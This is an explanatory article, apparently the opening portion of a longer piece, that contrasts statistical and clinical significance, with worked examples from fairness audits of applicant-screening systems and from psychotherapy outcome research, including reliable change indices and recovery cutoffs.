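# Clinical and statistical significance in judging differences between groups

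## What does a significance test say about a difference between groups?

Statistical significance and clinical significance are two standards for judging a difference between groups. A difference is statistically significant when a result like it would be unlikely, by a preset standard, if there were no true difference. Clinical significance is about whether a treatment makes a real difference in the everyday life of clients or those around them. The psychologist Alan Kazdin and other psychotherapy researchers developed the idea of clinical significance from the 1970s onward, because a therapy could produce a statistically significant difference without anyone knowing whether its clients' lives had improved. Outside clinical settings, the corresponding term is practical significance, which means that a difference is large enough to matter for a stated purpose.

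A difference between groups can be statistically significant but too small to matter, and a study can fail to detect a difference that matters a great deal. Psychotherapy researchers have worried about this for decades. Auditors face the same problem when they check whether a decision system, such as software that screens job applicants, treats men and women or older and younger people differently. The rates for two groups almost never match exactly, so auditors need a way to identify the differences worth acting on. They often turn first to a significance test, but the test alone doesn't show which differences those are.

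### A one-point gap

Suppose an auditor has records of 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and finds that a screening system selected 50% of group A and 49% of group B. A different sample would have produced slightly different rates, so a one-point gap could appear even if the system selects from both groups at the same rate in the long run. A significance test calculates how unusual the observed gap would be if there were no true difference, an assumption called the null hypothesis.

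The yardstick is the standard error, roughly the typical distance by which chance alone would separate the two rates. Under the null hypothesis both observed rates are estimates of one common rate, which is the reason Emory University's *Hypothesis Tests for Proportions (Two Samples)* gives for combining the groups into a single pooled rate. With n people in each group, the calculation is:

standard error = √(2 × pooled rate × (1 − pooled rate) ÷ n)

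z = difference in rates ÷ standard error

Here the pooled rate is 49.5% and the standard error is 2.24 percentage points, so z is 1 ÷ 2.24, or 0.45. The observed gap is less than half the size of the gap that chance alone would typically produce.

The p-value, calculated from z, is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions behind the calculation were correct. For z = 0.45 it is 0.65, so about two in three audits of a perfectly even system would show a gap of one point or more. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, which for this test means a z beyond 1.96 in either direction. The one-point gap falls far short of that threshold.

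The table shows what happens when the auditor has more records but the rates stay the same. It also compares rates of 60% and 50% in two very small groups.

| Selection rates | People per group | z | p-value | 95% confidence interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 49% | 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.65 | −3.4 to +5.4 points |
| 50% and 49% | 10,000 | 1.41 | 0.16 | −0.4 to +2.4 points |
| 50% and 49% | 100,000 | 4.47 | 0.000008 | +0.6 to +1.4 points |
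| 60% and 50% | 40 | 0.90 | 0.37 | −12 to +32 points |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with a hundred times as many people, the same gap gives a z ten times as large. At 100,000 people per group, the one-point gap is highly significant, but it is still one point. An applicant from group B faces the same odds as before, and the auditor knows those odds more precisely.

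The last column holds the confidence interval, the range of true differences that the data do not rule out at a stated level, usually 95%. The 95% interval is the observed difference plus and minus 1.96 standard errors, computed this time from each group's own rate because the analyst no longer assumes that the two rates are equal. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, describe the interval as a summary of many tests, containing every hypothetical true difference that would give a p-value above 0.05 if tested. They also warn that the 95% refers to how often intervals computed this way would contain the true difference over very many valid studies, not to the probability that one particular interval contains it.

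The intervals are much more useful to the auditor than the p-values. With 1,000 people per group, the true difference could be five points in favour of group A or three in favour of group B, and the audit has settled very little. With 100,000, the true difference is almost certainly somewhere near one point. If one point is too small to matter for the purpose at hand, the largest audit is the best evidence available that the system is close to even, and it is also the only one of the three that a significance test would flag. (Equivalence tests make a formal procedure out of this way of reading an interval.)

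### A ten-point gap that the test misses

In the second comparison, the system selects 24 of 40 people in one group and 20 of 40 in the other. The gap is ten times as large as before, but z is only 0.9. The data would not support an auditor's conclusion that there is "no difference between the groups". The interval runs from a selection rate 12 percentage points higher in the second group to one 32 points higher in the first, so it includes both zero and disparities that few people would dismiss.

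The problem is low power. Power is the probability that a study gets a statistically significant result when there is a true difference of a stated size. If the true rates are 60% and 50%, an audit with 40 people per group has power of about 15%, so it would usually miss the gap. Detecting a gap like this one with 80% power takes 392 people per group (Cohen, 1992, *A Power Primer*).

Jacob Cohen, a psychologist at New York University, spent three decades trying to get his colleagues to do this calculation before they collected data. In *Things I Have Learned (So Far)* (1990), he recalls being taught in graduate school that the proper sample size was 30 cases per group. He later found that such a study has a 47% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. A fellow student with 20 cases per group had a 33% chance, got nonsignificant results, and used them to "demolish" a branch of psychoanalytic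 theory. When Cohen surveyed the 1960 volume of a leading psychology journal, he found median power of 0.46 for medium effects. He cites a later survey that found no material improvement in the 1984 volume of the journal's successor. Seven studies in that volume had treated a nonsignificant result as confirming that there was no effect, and their median power to detect a medium effect was 0.25.

The 80% target is itself a convention that implies a judgement about harm. Accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of a miss makes sense if a false alarm is about four times as bad as a miss. That may be reasonable for a laboratory psychologist who would rather miss a real effect than report a spurious one. It is much less clearly reasonable for an audit, where a miss leaves real applicants at a disadvantage and a false alarm may lead only to a second look.

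### What the p-value leaves out

By the 2010s enough researchers were misreading p-values that the American Statistical Association took its first formal position on a specific matter of statistical practice. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) sets out six principles. The fifth, which bears most directly on differences between groups, is that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result. Any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if the sample is large enough or the measurement precise enough, and a large effect can produce a large p-value if the sample is small. The table above has an example of each.

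The p-value is also not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, because its calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.37 for the ten-point gap does not mean there is a 37% chance that the system is even-handed. The statement also warns that a large p-value is not evidence in favour of the null hypothesis, since many other hypotheses may fit the data equally well or better. It adds that business and policy decisions, like scientific conclusions, should not rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

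Greenland and colleagues list 25 such misreadings. One that matters a good deal for comparing audits of different systems is thinking that two results conflict because one is significant and the other is not. If two trials both find a difference of exactly 3 units, with standard errors of 2 and 1, their p-values are 0.13 and 0.003, but their estimates of the effect are identical. The same mistake can make a large employer look discriminatory and a small one look blameless when their selection rates are identical.

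They also stress that a small p-value counts against the whole set of assumptions behind it, including but not limited to the null hypothesis. One of these assumptions is that nobody chose to present the result because its p-value was small. An auditor who compares many pairs of groups on many outcomes and reports the most striking gap violates that assumption. Cohen calculates that with 60 tests at the 0.05 level and no real associations, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 95%.

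Cohen's deeper complaint is that the null hypothesis, taken literally, is always false. Two real populations never have exactly the same average or rate. If so, a test with a large enough sample will always reject the null hypothesis, and a rejection mostly shows that the sample was large. Cohen's example is a newspaper story about a study of nearly 14,000 children, which reported a significant link between height and intelligence. With that many children, a correlation of 0.0278 would be significant even at the 0.001 level (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). The actual correlation was about 0.11. Assuming for the sake of argument that the link was causal, Cohen calculated that raising a child's IQ by 30 points would take enough growth hormone to add three and a half feet of height.

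It is debatable whether a difference between groups can ever be exactly zero, but the practical point seems right for fairness audits. A system that processes millions of applications will show a statistically significant difference between almost any two groups. An auditor who treats significance as the test of fairness will find nearly every large system unfair and pass many small ones.

Statisticians still disagree about what to do with the significance threshold. In an editorial with two co-authors, Wasserstein (2019) urged researchers to stop using the term "statistically significant". The *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* (2021), published in Amstat News, defends significance tests as important tools when researchers apply and interpret them properly. Others want to keep the threshold but lower it from 0.05 to 0.005. Looking back over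 the decade since the 2016 statement, Matthews (2026) reports that this is by far the most widely cited recent proposal.

A lower threshold may well help with published findings that fail to replicate, as its proponents intended, but it doesn't show whether a difference is large. The one-point gap among 100,000 people still passes the 0.005 standard easily, and the ten-point gap among 40 becomes even harder to detect. There is little dispute between the camps about practical importance. According to the editorial, readers should conclude nothing about it from significance or its absence, and the task force says that significance is not necessarily a measure of practical significance. The task force adds that where a decision needs a threshold, people should define it explicitly from the goals of the study and the consequences of a wrong decision. Neither 0.05 nor 0.005 is based on the goals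 of any particular hiring system or the consequences of a wrong decision there.

### Measuring the size of a difference

An effect size measures how large a difference is, in raw units, as a ratio or in standard deviations. For two rates, the simplest effect size is the difference between them, which is one percentage point for 50% and 49%. The ratio of the same rates is 49 ÷ 50, or 0.98. For selection rates, one group's rate divided by that of the most-selected group is called the selection ratio or impact ratio. For selection rates of 60% and 50%, it is 0.83.

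Differences and ratios can give different impressions. Rates of 2% and 1% are one point apart, but their ratio is 0.5, so members of one group are half as likely to be selected. Which description is better depends on the use. The difference gives the number of people affected (one more rejection per hundred applicants), while the ratio compares the two groups' chances of selection. Neither can be calculated from the other alone, so a careful report also gives the underlying rates.

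For outcomes measured on a scale, such as symptom scores or test results, researchers can use Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely individuals within a group vary. If two groups differ by 7.5 IQ points and the standard deviation is 15, d is 0.5. Because the units cancel, researchers can use d to compare results from different questionnaires.

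Cohen called an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. He intended a medium effect to be visible to the naked eye of a careful observer, and a small one to be noticeably smaller but not trivial. He acknowledged that he had set the values subjectively and warned that the labels are relative to the field and the research method. He recommended them only where there is no better basis for judging size, but many researchers have used them as if they measured importance.

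For rates, the labels can be quite misleading about whether a difference calls for action. On Cohen's separate scale for comparing two proportions, the difference between 40% and 50% counts as small, and so does the difference between 5% and 10%. But if a system wrongly turns away 5% of one group and 10% of another, the second group suffers the error twice as often.

A large d also doesn't guarantee that a difference matters. In *Clinical Significance*, Jacobson and Truax (1991) imagine an obesity treatment whose clients lose two pounds on average while an untreated control group loses nothing. If people within each group vary little, the standardized effect can be very large. With a standard deviation of one pound, d would be 2, far beyond Cohen's threshold for a large effect, even though the clients lost only two pounds on average. d measures the difference between the group means relative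 to the variation among individuals, which is irrelevant to a client who wants to lose fifty pounds.

An influential 1980 review of psychotherapy research found moderate average effect sizes and concluded that psychotherapy is beneficial. Jacobson and Truax replied that the conclusion did not follow, because benefit depends on standards that clients, clinicians and researchers bring from outside the data. They conceded that large effects are more likely to matter than small ones, which seems right. The effect size d is weak evidence about importance, and it is a mistake to treat it as conclusive.

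Conversely, a very small effect can matter in practice. Wuensch (2019) cites a trial in which the correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack was 0.034, negligible by any of the usual labels. An effect of that size can still be well worth having, because aspirin is cheap and a heart attack is serious.

### Gaps in selection and gaps in error

A fairness gap is a difference between groups in a system's selection rate, error rate or another measure of how it treats people. The same system can have different gaps on different measures. Suppose the screening system from the first example has processed 1,000 applicants from each group, and a panel of experts has since judged which were qualified.

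| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Selected | 500 | 490 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified but rejected | 50 | 100 |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Unqualified but selected | 50 | 90 |

The selection rates are 50% and 49%, a one-point gap with z = 0.45. The error rates differ much more. The system rejects 10% of the qualified applicants in group A and 20% of those in group B, a ten-point gap with z = 4.4 and a 95% interval from about 6 to 14 points. It also selects 18% of the unqualified applicants in group B, against 10% in group A. The two kinds of error nearly cancel in the totals, so an auditor who looked only at selection rates would see an almost even system and miss that it rejects qualified applicants from group B twice as often as those from group A.

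Error rates are harder to estimate than selection rates. Someone has to establish who was in fact qualified, and the panel's judgement may itself be biased. Each error rate also rests on only part of the sample (here 500 people per group instead of 1,000), which widens the interval for a gap of any given size. If the auditor has every decision the system has ever made, the past gap is an exact count with no sampling error, and a significance test is informative only about what the system would do in the long run with further applicants like these.

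The choice between a difference and a ratio also matters more for errors. Among 1,000 qualified applicants, the system wrongly rejects 20% in one group and 10% in the other, a ratio of 2. It correctly accepts 80% and 90%, a ratio of 0.89. The difference is ten points in both cases.

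## What did Kazdin mean by clinical significance?

A gap of ten points and a ratio of 2 both measure how far apart two groups are, but not how the difference affects the people in them. Clinical researchers had the same problem with symptom scores. Some early attempts to address it came from applied behaviour analysis, a field that treats problems by changing what people do and measures success by observing their behaviour.

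When Donald Baer, Montrose Wolf and Todd Risley set out the principles of applied behavior analysis in 1968, they already wanted more than a detectable change. Athabasca University's *Applied Behavior Analysis* quotes their warning that an application has failed if it does not produce "large enough effects for practical value". But they distrusted asking people whether an effect had practical value. In a passage that appears in *Why is survey research in behavior analysis so god awful bad* (2025), a blog post from the field's international association, ABAI, they argued that getting an impotent man to say he is no longer impotent is worth little, because they cared about what he could do.

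Kazdin's "Assessing the clinical or applied importance of behavior change through social validation" (1977) and Wolf's "Social validity" (1978) then argued for including other people's judgement. Wolf argued that a field aspiring to social importance must "develop systems that allow our consumers to provide us feedback" (quoted in *Rethinking the Place of Qualitative Methods in Behavior Analysis*). He wanted consumers to judge a treatment's goals, procedures and effects. Kazdin's paper is mainly about the effects, and it describes two methods for judging them.

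### Comparing with peers and asking people who know the client

The first procedure, social comparison, compares the client with peers who have no identified problem. Morgan-López (2024), in *Beyond Jacobson & Truax*, quotes Kazdin's criterion that a change can be important if it brings behaviour "within the range of socially acceptable levels".

*Preventative Intervention for Social, Emotional and Behavioural Difficulties in Toddlers*, a pilot study of an early intervention for toddlers and their families, used a modern version of this comparison, with published norms in place of actual peers. Before the intervention, 15 children scored in the clinical range for oppositional and defiant behaviour on a standard checklist. Afterwards, 13 of them had left that range, with changes larger than measurement error would plausibly produce. Six of the eight children who started in the clinical range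 for emotional problems did the same. These results are much easier to interpret than an average drop in points, because most people have some idea of what an ordinary toddler is like.

The weak point of social comparison is the choice of peers. If half the pupils in a class are disruptive, a boy who becomes typical of the class is still disruptive. The standard can also be out of reach. Kazdin later gave autism as an example of a condition where it may not be realistic to aim for clients to become indistinguishable from unaffected peers. A treatment could greatly help such a client without meeting the criterion.

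The second procedure, subjective evaluation, asks people who know the client, or who are otherwise well placed to judge, whether the change matters. Suppose marital therapy gets a husband to pay his wife five compliments a week instead of one. An observer can count the compliments, but only the wife can say whether she feels more appreciated, and she may not. In a follow-up article, which Athabasca University quotes, Baer, Wolf and Risley similarly conceded that their fellow behaviour analysts may have taught many social skills without checking whether anyone's social life got better.

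Asking people has its own problems. *Social validity as an interactive process* points out that people who fill in rating scales under their own names may give favourable ratings out of kindness to the therapist. Researchers may also ask the wrong people. In research on behavioural interventions for autism, the ratings usually come from parents or the staff who deliver the intervention, and rarely from autistic people themselves. *The Social Validity of Behavioral Interventions* suggests that this may partly explain why many autistic people find these interventions unacceptable even though the field regards them as successful. A questionnaire that goes only to teachers can't show that a change they value doesn't matter to the child.

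Many researchers don't ask other people whether a programme's effects matter. *Social Validity Assessment in Social Competence Interventions for Preschool Children* reviewed 90 studies of programmes to improve preschool children's social competence. Of these, 24 reported any assessment of social validity, and 19 assessed the social validity of the effects. Other people's opinions seem an obvious thing to collect, since the programmes were meant to help children get on with others.

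### The 1999 definition

Over the next two decades the two procedures developed somewhat separately. Neil Jacobson and his colleagues turned the comparison with peers into statistical cutoffs for individual clients, and Philip Kendall and his colleagues turned it into a test of whether a treated group resembles a normal one. In *Identifying and Developing Empirically Supported Child and Adolescent Treatments*, Kazdin and Weisz (1998) listed tests of clinical significance next to randomized trials among the worthwhile features of research on treatments for children.

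In June 1999 the *Journal of Consulting and Clinical Psychology* brought these lines of work together in a special section. *Assessing social validity in clinical treatment research* (Foster and Mash, 1999) explained how clinical researchers could use the behaviour analysts' ideas. Jacobson's group reviewed its own approach in *Methods for defining and determining the clinical significance of treatment effects* (1999). Kazdin wrote the commentary on the other articles.

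In his commentary *The meanings and measurement of clinical significance*, Kazdin (1999) defined clinical significance as the practical value of an intervention's effect, meaning whether it makes a real difference in everyday life to the clients or to the people they interact with. Under this definition, a better questionnaire score counts only as evidence that everyday life has improved. Benefits to other people also count, as when treatment stops a boy from hitting his sister.

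"Real" is a slightly treacherous word here. When Jacobson and Truax write that statistical tests are about real differences, they mean differences that are not flukes of sampling. Kazdin means differences that someone would notice in daily life. It helps to split the matter into three questions:

- Is the difference real, or could chance plausibly have produced it?
- How large is it?
- What does it change in someone's life?

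In a large trial of a therapy for panic attacks, treated clients might go from an average of eight attacks a month to six, while untreated clients stay at eight. A significance test or a confidence interval helps researchers judge whether chance could explain the difference. The effect size, two fewer attacks a month, is a measure of how large the difference is. Neither helps much in judging whether the therapy has made a practical difference to a client's daily life. One client who goes from eight attacks to six may start taking the bus to work again, while another with the same reduction still doesn't leave the house. Researchers have to collect information about these activities separately, because they can't get it from the attack counts.

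Researchers have answered the third question in many ways. Jacobson and Truax list several criteria from the literature, including a high percentage of clients improving, a change that peers and family can recognize, the disappearance of the original problem, and a lower risk of future illness. They found little consensus about which to use. The same client can easily meet one criterion but not another. For example, a man who halves his drinking may have a much lower risk of liver disease while his wife notices no difference.

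The meanings of clinical significance and social validity have also diverged since the 1970s. *Effectiveness of Psychosocial Interventions for Youth With Mild Intellectual Disabilities*, a 2025 meta-analysis, recorded them as separate features of each study. It used Kazdin's sense of clinical significance, a noticeable difference in daily life, and treated social validity as whether consumers found a treatment's goals, procedures and effects acceptable. A treatment can have one without the other, for instance if it improves clients' daily lives but they hate the procedures.

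### Large change, small change and no change

Kazdin held that clinical significance depends on the goal of the therapy and not just on how much symptoms change, so he thought a large change, a small change or no change at all could be clinically significant.

The familiar case of clinical significance is a large change, as when a woman who had panic attacks every day no longer has any. But the size of the change is not quite what matters, because someone with a compulsion who cuts his hand-washing from six hours a day to three has improved greatly by most measures and may still be unable to hold a job.

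A small change can be clinically significant when a person is close to a practical threshold. A depressed father may score only a little better on a symptom scale but have the energy to get his children to school. A boy's aggression may fall only slightly, but enough for his school to drop its plan to exclude him.

The case of no change is the most surprising, but it has many plausible examples. Some symptoms don't go away, and therapy may aim to help people cope with them. After treatment, a person with tinnitus may still hear ringing at the same volume but sleep through the night and return to work. Researchers who measured only the loudness of the ringing would conclude that the treatment had failed. Since the goal was coping, they should also have measured outcomes such as sleep and work.

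A researcher could use this argument to excuse any failed therapy by looking at flat symptom scores and deciding that the goal was coping all along. The best protection is to state the goal, and the outcome that would show success, before treatment starts. Kazdin's proposals point in this direction, since he wanted researchers to develop a typology of therapy goals and tie the assessment of clinical significance to them. He also wanted them to examine whether commonly used cutoffs corresponded to anything in clients' lives, a concern he returned to two years later in *Almost clinically significant (p < .10)* (Kazdin, 2001).

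The argument that no fixed amount of symptom change can be the threshold for every therapy seems right, because the amount that matters depends on what the treatment was for.

### One person, an average and a share

So far the question has mostly been about one client at a time, but a trial compares groups. There are three different quantities that people may have in mind when they say that a treatment made a difference:

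- the change within one person, from before treatment to after it
- the difference between the averages of two groups
- the difference between the shares of two groups that reach some standard, such as scoring in the healthy range.

A good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on the others. For example, two therapies might each be given to 100 clients, whose symptoms are scored on a scale where lower is better and 20 or below is healthy. Therapy A improves every client's score by 5 points, while Therapy B improves 25 clients' scores by 20 points and leaves the other 75 unchanged. The average improvement is 5 points in both.

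| | Average improvement | Share in healthy range if all start at 30 | Share in healthy range if all start at 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy A | 5 points | 0% | 100% |
| Therapy B | 5 points | 25% | 25% |

Therapy B looks better by 25 percentage points if everyone starts at 30, but therapy A looks better by 75 points if everyone starts at 24, even though neither therapy has changed. The share of people who meet the standard depends on how the changes are spread among them and how far from the standard they start, and the average change doesn't show either of these.

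Real studies have the same problem. In a study of young offenders in US prisons who ate a reduced-sugar diet for three months, serious incidents fell by 47%. The natural reading is that the typical inmate became about half as troublesome. In fact the whole reduction came from 16% of the 1,382 participants, as *The Efficacy of Nutritional Interventions in Reducing Childhood/Youth Aggressive and Antisocial Behavior* reports. (This may be less odd than it sounds, since a few inmates probably caused most of the incidents to begin with and the rest had little room to improve.)

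Comparing averages also doesn't show how many people got worse or failed to improve. Morgan-López describes a trial of the Coping Power programme with 360 children at risk of aggressive behaviour, in which some schools ran it one-to-one and others in groups of six. Earlier researchers had worried that putting aggressive children together might make some of them worse. Between 20% and 30% of the children failed to improve or got worse, and the proportion was significantly higher in the group version.

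Shares have a weakness too, because they depend heavily on how researchers decide who has reached the standard. Morgan-López also reports a trial with veterans who had both post-traumatic stress disorder and a substance use problem. When the researchers scored the veterans with a model that gave symptoms different weights, 75% of those on one treatment improved significantly, against 41% on the other. When they scored the same veterans by simply counting symptoms, the figure was 89% for both treatments.

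A change in one person also doesn't show that the treatment caused it, as Langkaas, Hoffart and Wampold warn therapists in *Did I Make a Difference with My Client?* (2018). People often get better without help. If 40% of treated clients reach the healthy range and 30% of untreated clients do too, the treatment accounts for ten percentage points. Nobody can tell from the scores which of the treated clients who recovered would have done so anyway.

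A gap in selection rates is a difference between groups in the share of people who meet a standard, which here is being selected. Audits usually have no before-and-after scores for applicants, so the question of how much each person changed mostly doesn't apply. The question of how much the result affects someone's life still does, and the size of the gap doesn't settle it. With a ten-point gap, ten more people in every hundred miss out in one group than in the other, whether the selection is for a job interview or a discount code. But those who miss an interview may lose much more.

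## How is it decided that one person has changed enough?

To compare the shares of clients who recovered under two treatments, researchers first need a rule for deciding whether any one client has recovered. The most popular rule comes from a 1984 paper by Neil Jacobson, William Follette and Dirk Revenstorf. The standard account of it is a 1991 article by Jacobson and Truax, which had been cited about 13,000 times by January 2024, according to Morgan-López.

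Under the rule, a client has changed enough if they finish therapy with a score on the healthy side of a cutoff and the score has moved further than measurement error alone would be likely to move it. Jacobson and his colleagues thought in 1984 that an effect could not be clinically significant if nothing had changed. Kazdin disagreed, because he thought therapy could help someone cope with symptoms that stay the same. The two views are easier to reconcile if researchers measure coping as well as symptoms, because improved coping would then count as a change.

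### Where the client ends up

Jacobson and his colleagues assumed that people expect therapy to return clients to normal functioning. They pictured a clinical population of people with the problem and a healthy population of people without it. A client starts therapy in the clinical population and, if therapy succeeds, ends in the healthy one. The researchers proposed three possible cutoffs, a, b and c, for judging whether a client has made this move.

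In the 1991 worked example, higher scores are better. The clinical population has a mean of 40, the healthy population has a mean of 60, and both have a standard deviation of 7.5. The last two columns of the table assume that scores in both populations follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution.

| Cutoff | Rule | Score in the example | Clinical population above it | Healthy population below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
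| a | two standard deviations above the clinical mean | 55 | 2% | 25% |
| b | two standard deviations below the healthy mean | 45 | 25% | 2% |
| c | equally far from both means, in standard deviations | 50 | 9% | 9% |

When the two populations overlap, as they do here, Jacobson and Truax prefer cutoff c, which uses information about both. In *Reliable and Clinically Significant Change (RCSC)*, the psychotherapy researcher Chris Evans adds that c is the only cutoff that misclassifies the same proportion of each population. A quarter of the people with the problem would pass cutoff b without treatment, and a quarter of healthy people would fail cutoff a.

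If the populations are far apart, b is the better choice. Suppose the healthy mean were 100 instead of 60. The value of a would still be 55, but b would be 85 and c would be 70. A client who reached 72 would pass c while still scoring nearly four standard deviations below the healthy mean. Only b would require a client to score within the healthy range.

Cutoff a is for measures that have no norms for healthy people, a common situation in psychotherapy research. But if each study calculates a from its own clients, the studies with the most severely ill clients get the easiest standard. Jacobson and two colleagues dealt with this problem for agoraphobia by pooling clients from several trials to set a single cutoff on a fear questionnaire.

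When the two standard deviations differ, c is no longer halfway between the means. Setting the two distances equal, (c − clinical mean) ÷ clinical SD = (healthy mean − c) ÷ healthy SD, and solving for c gives:

c = (healthy SD × clinical mean + clinical SD × healthy mean) ÷ (clinical SD + healthy SD)

If the clinical group has a mean of 40 and an SD of 10, and the healthy group has a mean of 60 and an SD of 5, the cutoff c is (5 × 40 + 10 × 60) ÷ 15, or 53.3. It is above the midpoint of 50 because a score of 50 is two standard deviations below the healthy mean but only one above the clinical mean.

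### How far the score has moved

A client who starts near the cutoff can cross it by luck, because people misread questions or fill in the form on a bad morning. Classical test theory treats every observed score as a true score plus random error. The reliability of a questionnaire is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between people. In the example it is 0.80, so the other 20% is error. The calculation then has three steps:

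standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability) = 7.5 × √0.20 = 3.35

standard error of the difference = √2 × 3.35 = 4.74

reliable change index = (score after − score before) ÷ 4.74

The standard error of measurement is the typical size of the error in one score. A change is the difference between two scores, each with its own error, and the variances of independent errors add, which is why the formula includes √2. The 1984 paper left out the √2. Christensen and Mendoza added it in 1986, and Evans's *Reliable Change Index (RCI)* records that the original authors immediately acknowledged the mistake.

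The client in the example scores 32.5 before therapy and 47.5 after it. The index is 15 ÷ 4.74, or 3.16. Measurement error alone would produce an index beyond 1.96 in either direction less than 5% of the time, so the change is reliable. Put another way, the smallest reliable change on this questionnaire is 1.96 × 4.74, or 9.3 points. (Some authors use the name "reliable change index" for this minimum instead of the ratio.)

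Blampied points out in *Reliable change and the reliable change index* (2022) that this is the logic of an ordinary significance test, with measurement error in place of sampling error. It also shares a common weakness of such tests, low power. If a client's true score rises by 10 points, half the distance between the two population means, the chance that this questionnaire will show a reliable change is only 56%. If it rises by 5 points, the chance is 18%. Blampied therefore calls clients who fall short "indeterminate", which is more accurate than the usual label, "unchanged".

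A more reliable questionnaire can detect smaller changes. Raising the reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 would lower the smallest reliable change from 9.3 points to 6.6. Researchers can also lower the 1.96 threshold. Neuropsychologists often use 1.645, and *Significant individual change should be used as a lower bound* (2024) mentions values as low as 0.994 for uses that need less certainty. At 0.994, about a third of people who had not changed would seem to have changed.

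*Beyond the Mean* (2026) adapts the same logic to language models. It checks whether a new version of a model has reliably changed on individual test questions, using repeated answers to each question in place of repeated tests of a client.

### Recovered, improved, unchanged or deteriorated

Together, the two conditions sort clients into four classes. The last column shows the final scores that would put the example client in each class, using cutoff c.

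| Class | Condition | Final score after starting at 32.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | reliable improvement that crosses the cutoff | above 50 |
| Improved | reliable improvement that stops short of the cutoff | about 42 to 50 |
| Unchanged | no reliable change in either direction | about 23 to 42 |
| Deteriorated | reliable change for the worse | below about 23 |

The client finishes at 47.5, which is past b (45) but short of c (50) and a (55). A researcher who uses b would report a recovery, while one who uses a or c would report an improvement. A client who went from 46 to 52 would finish past c but count as unchanged, because a six-point change is not reliable.

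Jacobson and Truax also tried the method on 30 couples who had received marital therapy. The couples averaged 81.6 before treatment on the Dyadic Adjustment Scale, a questionnaire about relationship quality. Cutoff a was 105.2, b was 79.4 and c was 96.5.

Cutoff b was useless because 20 of the 30 couples had already passed it before therapy began. The overlap between the populations would normally favour c, which was also almost identical to the cutoff of 97 that marital researchers usually used. But the norms came from a representative sample of married people, and the unhappily married among them lowered the "healthy" average, which made c too easy to reach. Jacobson and Truax chose a instead, reasoning that a couple who passed it had at least left the distressed population.

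By this standard, 10 couples recovered (33%), 9 improved (30%) and 11 did neither (37%). Only one of those 11 had reliably got worse. Based on the couples' individual scores, the customary cutoff of 97 would have raised the number who recovered to 15 (50%), without any difference in their marriages.

Measurement error also makes it uncertain which side of the cutoff a couple is really on. Jacobson and Truax drew a band of about 10 points on either side of 105.2, and 14 of the 30 couples fell inside it. If these couples are counted separately, 20% of the sample recovered, 33% were unchanged or worse, and 47% cannot be classified. This is probably the most honest way to summarize the data, but a clinician may have little use for a result that leaves nearly half the couples unclassified.

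### From individual clients to groups

Once every client has a class, researchers can compare two groups by the share of clients in each class. *Approaches to denote treatment outcome* argues that these shares are easier to interpret than changes in score.

The share of people who change enough has often been disappointingly low. When Jacobson and his colleagues reanalysed earlier trials of marital therapy, the treatments still did better than the control conditions, but fewer than half of the treated couples ended up in the happily married range. In 1989, Kazdin and three colleagues found that behavioural treatment outperformed another therapy for children with conduct problems, but most of the children remained in the clinical range on the main measures.

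Nathan Hansen, Michael Lambert and Evan Forman compared improvement rates in clinical trials and routine care in a well-known paper, *The Psychotherapy Dose-Response Effect and Its Implications for Treatment Delivery Services* (2002). In the trials they reviewed, between 58% and 67% of patients improved within an average of about 13 sessions. In a national database of more than 6,000 patients in routine care, about 20% improved, and the average patient had fewer than five sessions.

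A difference of roughly 40 percentage points is very large, but it doesn't show that therapists in routine care are less skilled, because their patients received less than half as much therapy and may also have differed from the start. A critic, Gray, objected, among other things, that the outcomes in routine care were not measured at the end of the last session, and that the most severely ill patients had benefited a good deal. Hansen, Lambert and Forman replied in *The psychotherapy dose effect in naturalistic settings revisited* that, even allowing for these limitations, patients in routine care clearly received less treatment and responded less well than patients in the trials.

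Differences in how ill people are at the start can seriously distort comparisons of the shares of patients who succeed. Wheeler, Orbell and Rakow (2023), in *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service Delivery*, analysed 7,064 patients from a British public therapy service. They compared two definitions of success, crossing a cutoff into the healthy range and improving reliably. Under either definition, patients had to succeed on both a depression and an anxiety questionnaire. Each column below includes only patients whose starting scores made success possible.

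| Depression at the start | Crossed the cutoffs | Improved reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 63.5% | 21.1% |
| Moderate | 49.8% | 34.4% |
| Moderately severe | 37.4% | 41.1% |
| Severe | 23.2% | 40.6% |

The pattern reverses because patients with mild depression start near the cutoff but have little room to improve. On the 27-point depression scale, a drop from 9 to 8 crosses the cutoff, but a drop from 24 to 12 does not.

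Suppose two clinics achieve these rates, but 80% of the first clinic's patients start with mild depression and 20% with severe depression, while the second clinic has the opposite mix. By the cutoffs, the first clinic succeeds with 55% of its patients and the second with 31%. By reliable improvement, the figures are 25% and 37%. Yet the two clinics are equally good at treating each kind of patient. A funder who paid clinics by the share of patients crossing the cutoffs would give them a reason to avoid severe cases, which is the main worry of Wheeler and colleagues.

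Dividing people at a cutoff also wastes information. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation between two averages with 80% power, researchers need 63 people per group. If they instead divide everyone at a cutoff midway between the averages and compare the shares above it, they need about 100 per group.

The same arithmetic applies to a screening system that selects applicants who score above a cutoff. Suppose the average scores of two groups differ by half a standard deviation. With a cutoff midway between the averages, the system selects 60% of one group and 40% of the other, a gap of 20 points and a selection ratio of 0.67. If the applicants and their scores stay the same but the cutoff rises to two standard deviations above the higher average, the system selects 2.3% and 0.6%. The gap shrinks to less than two points, but the ratio falls to 0.27.

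### Drifting scores and borrowed norms

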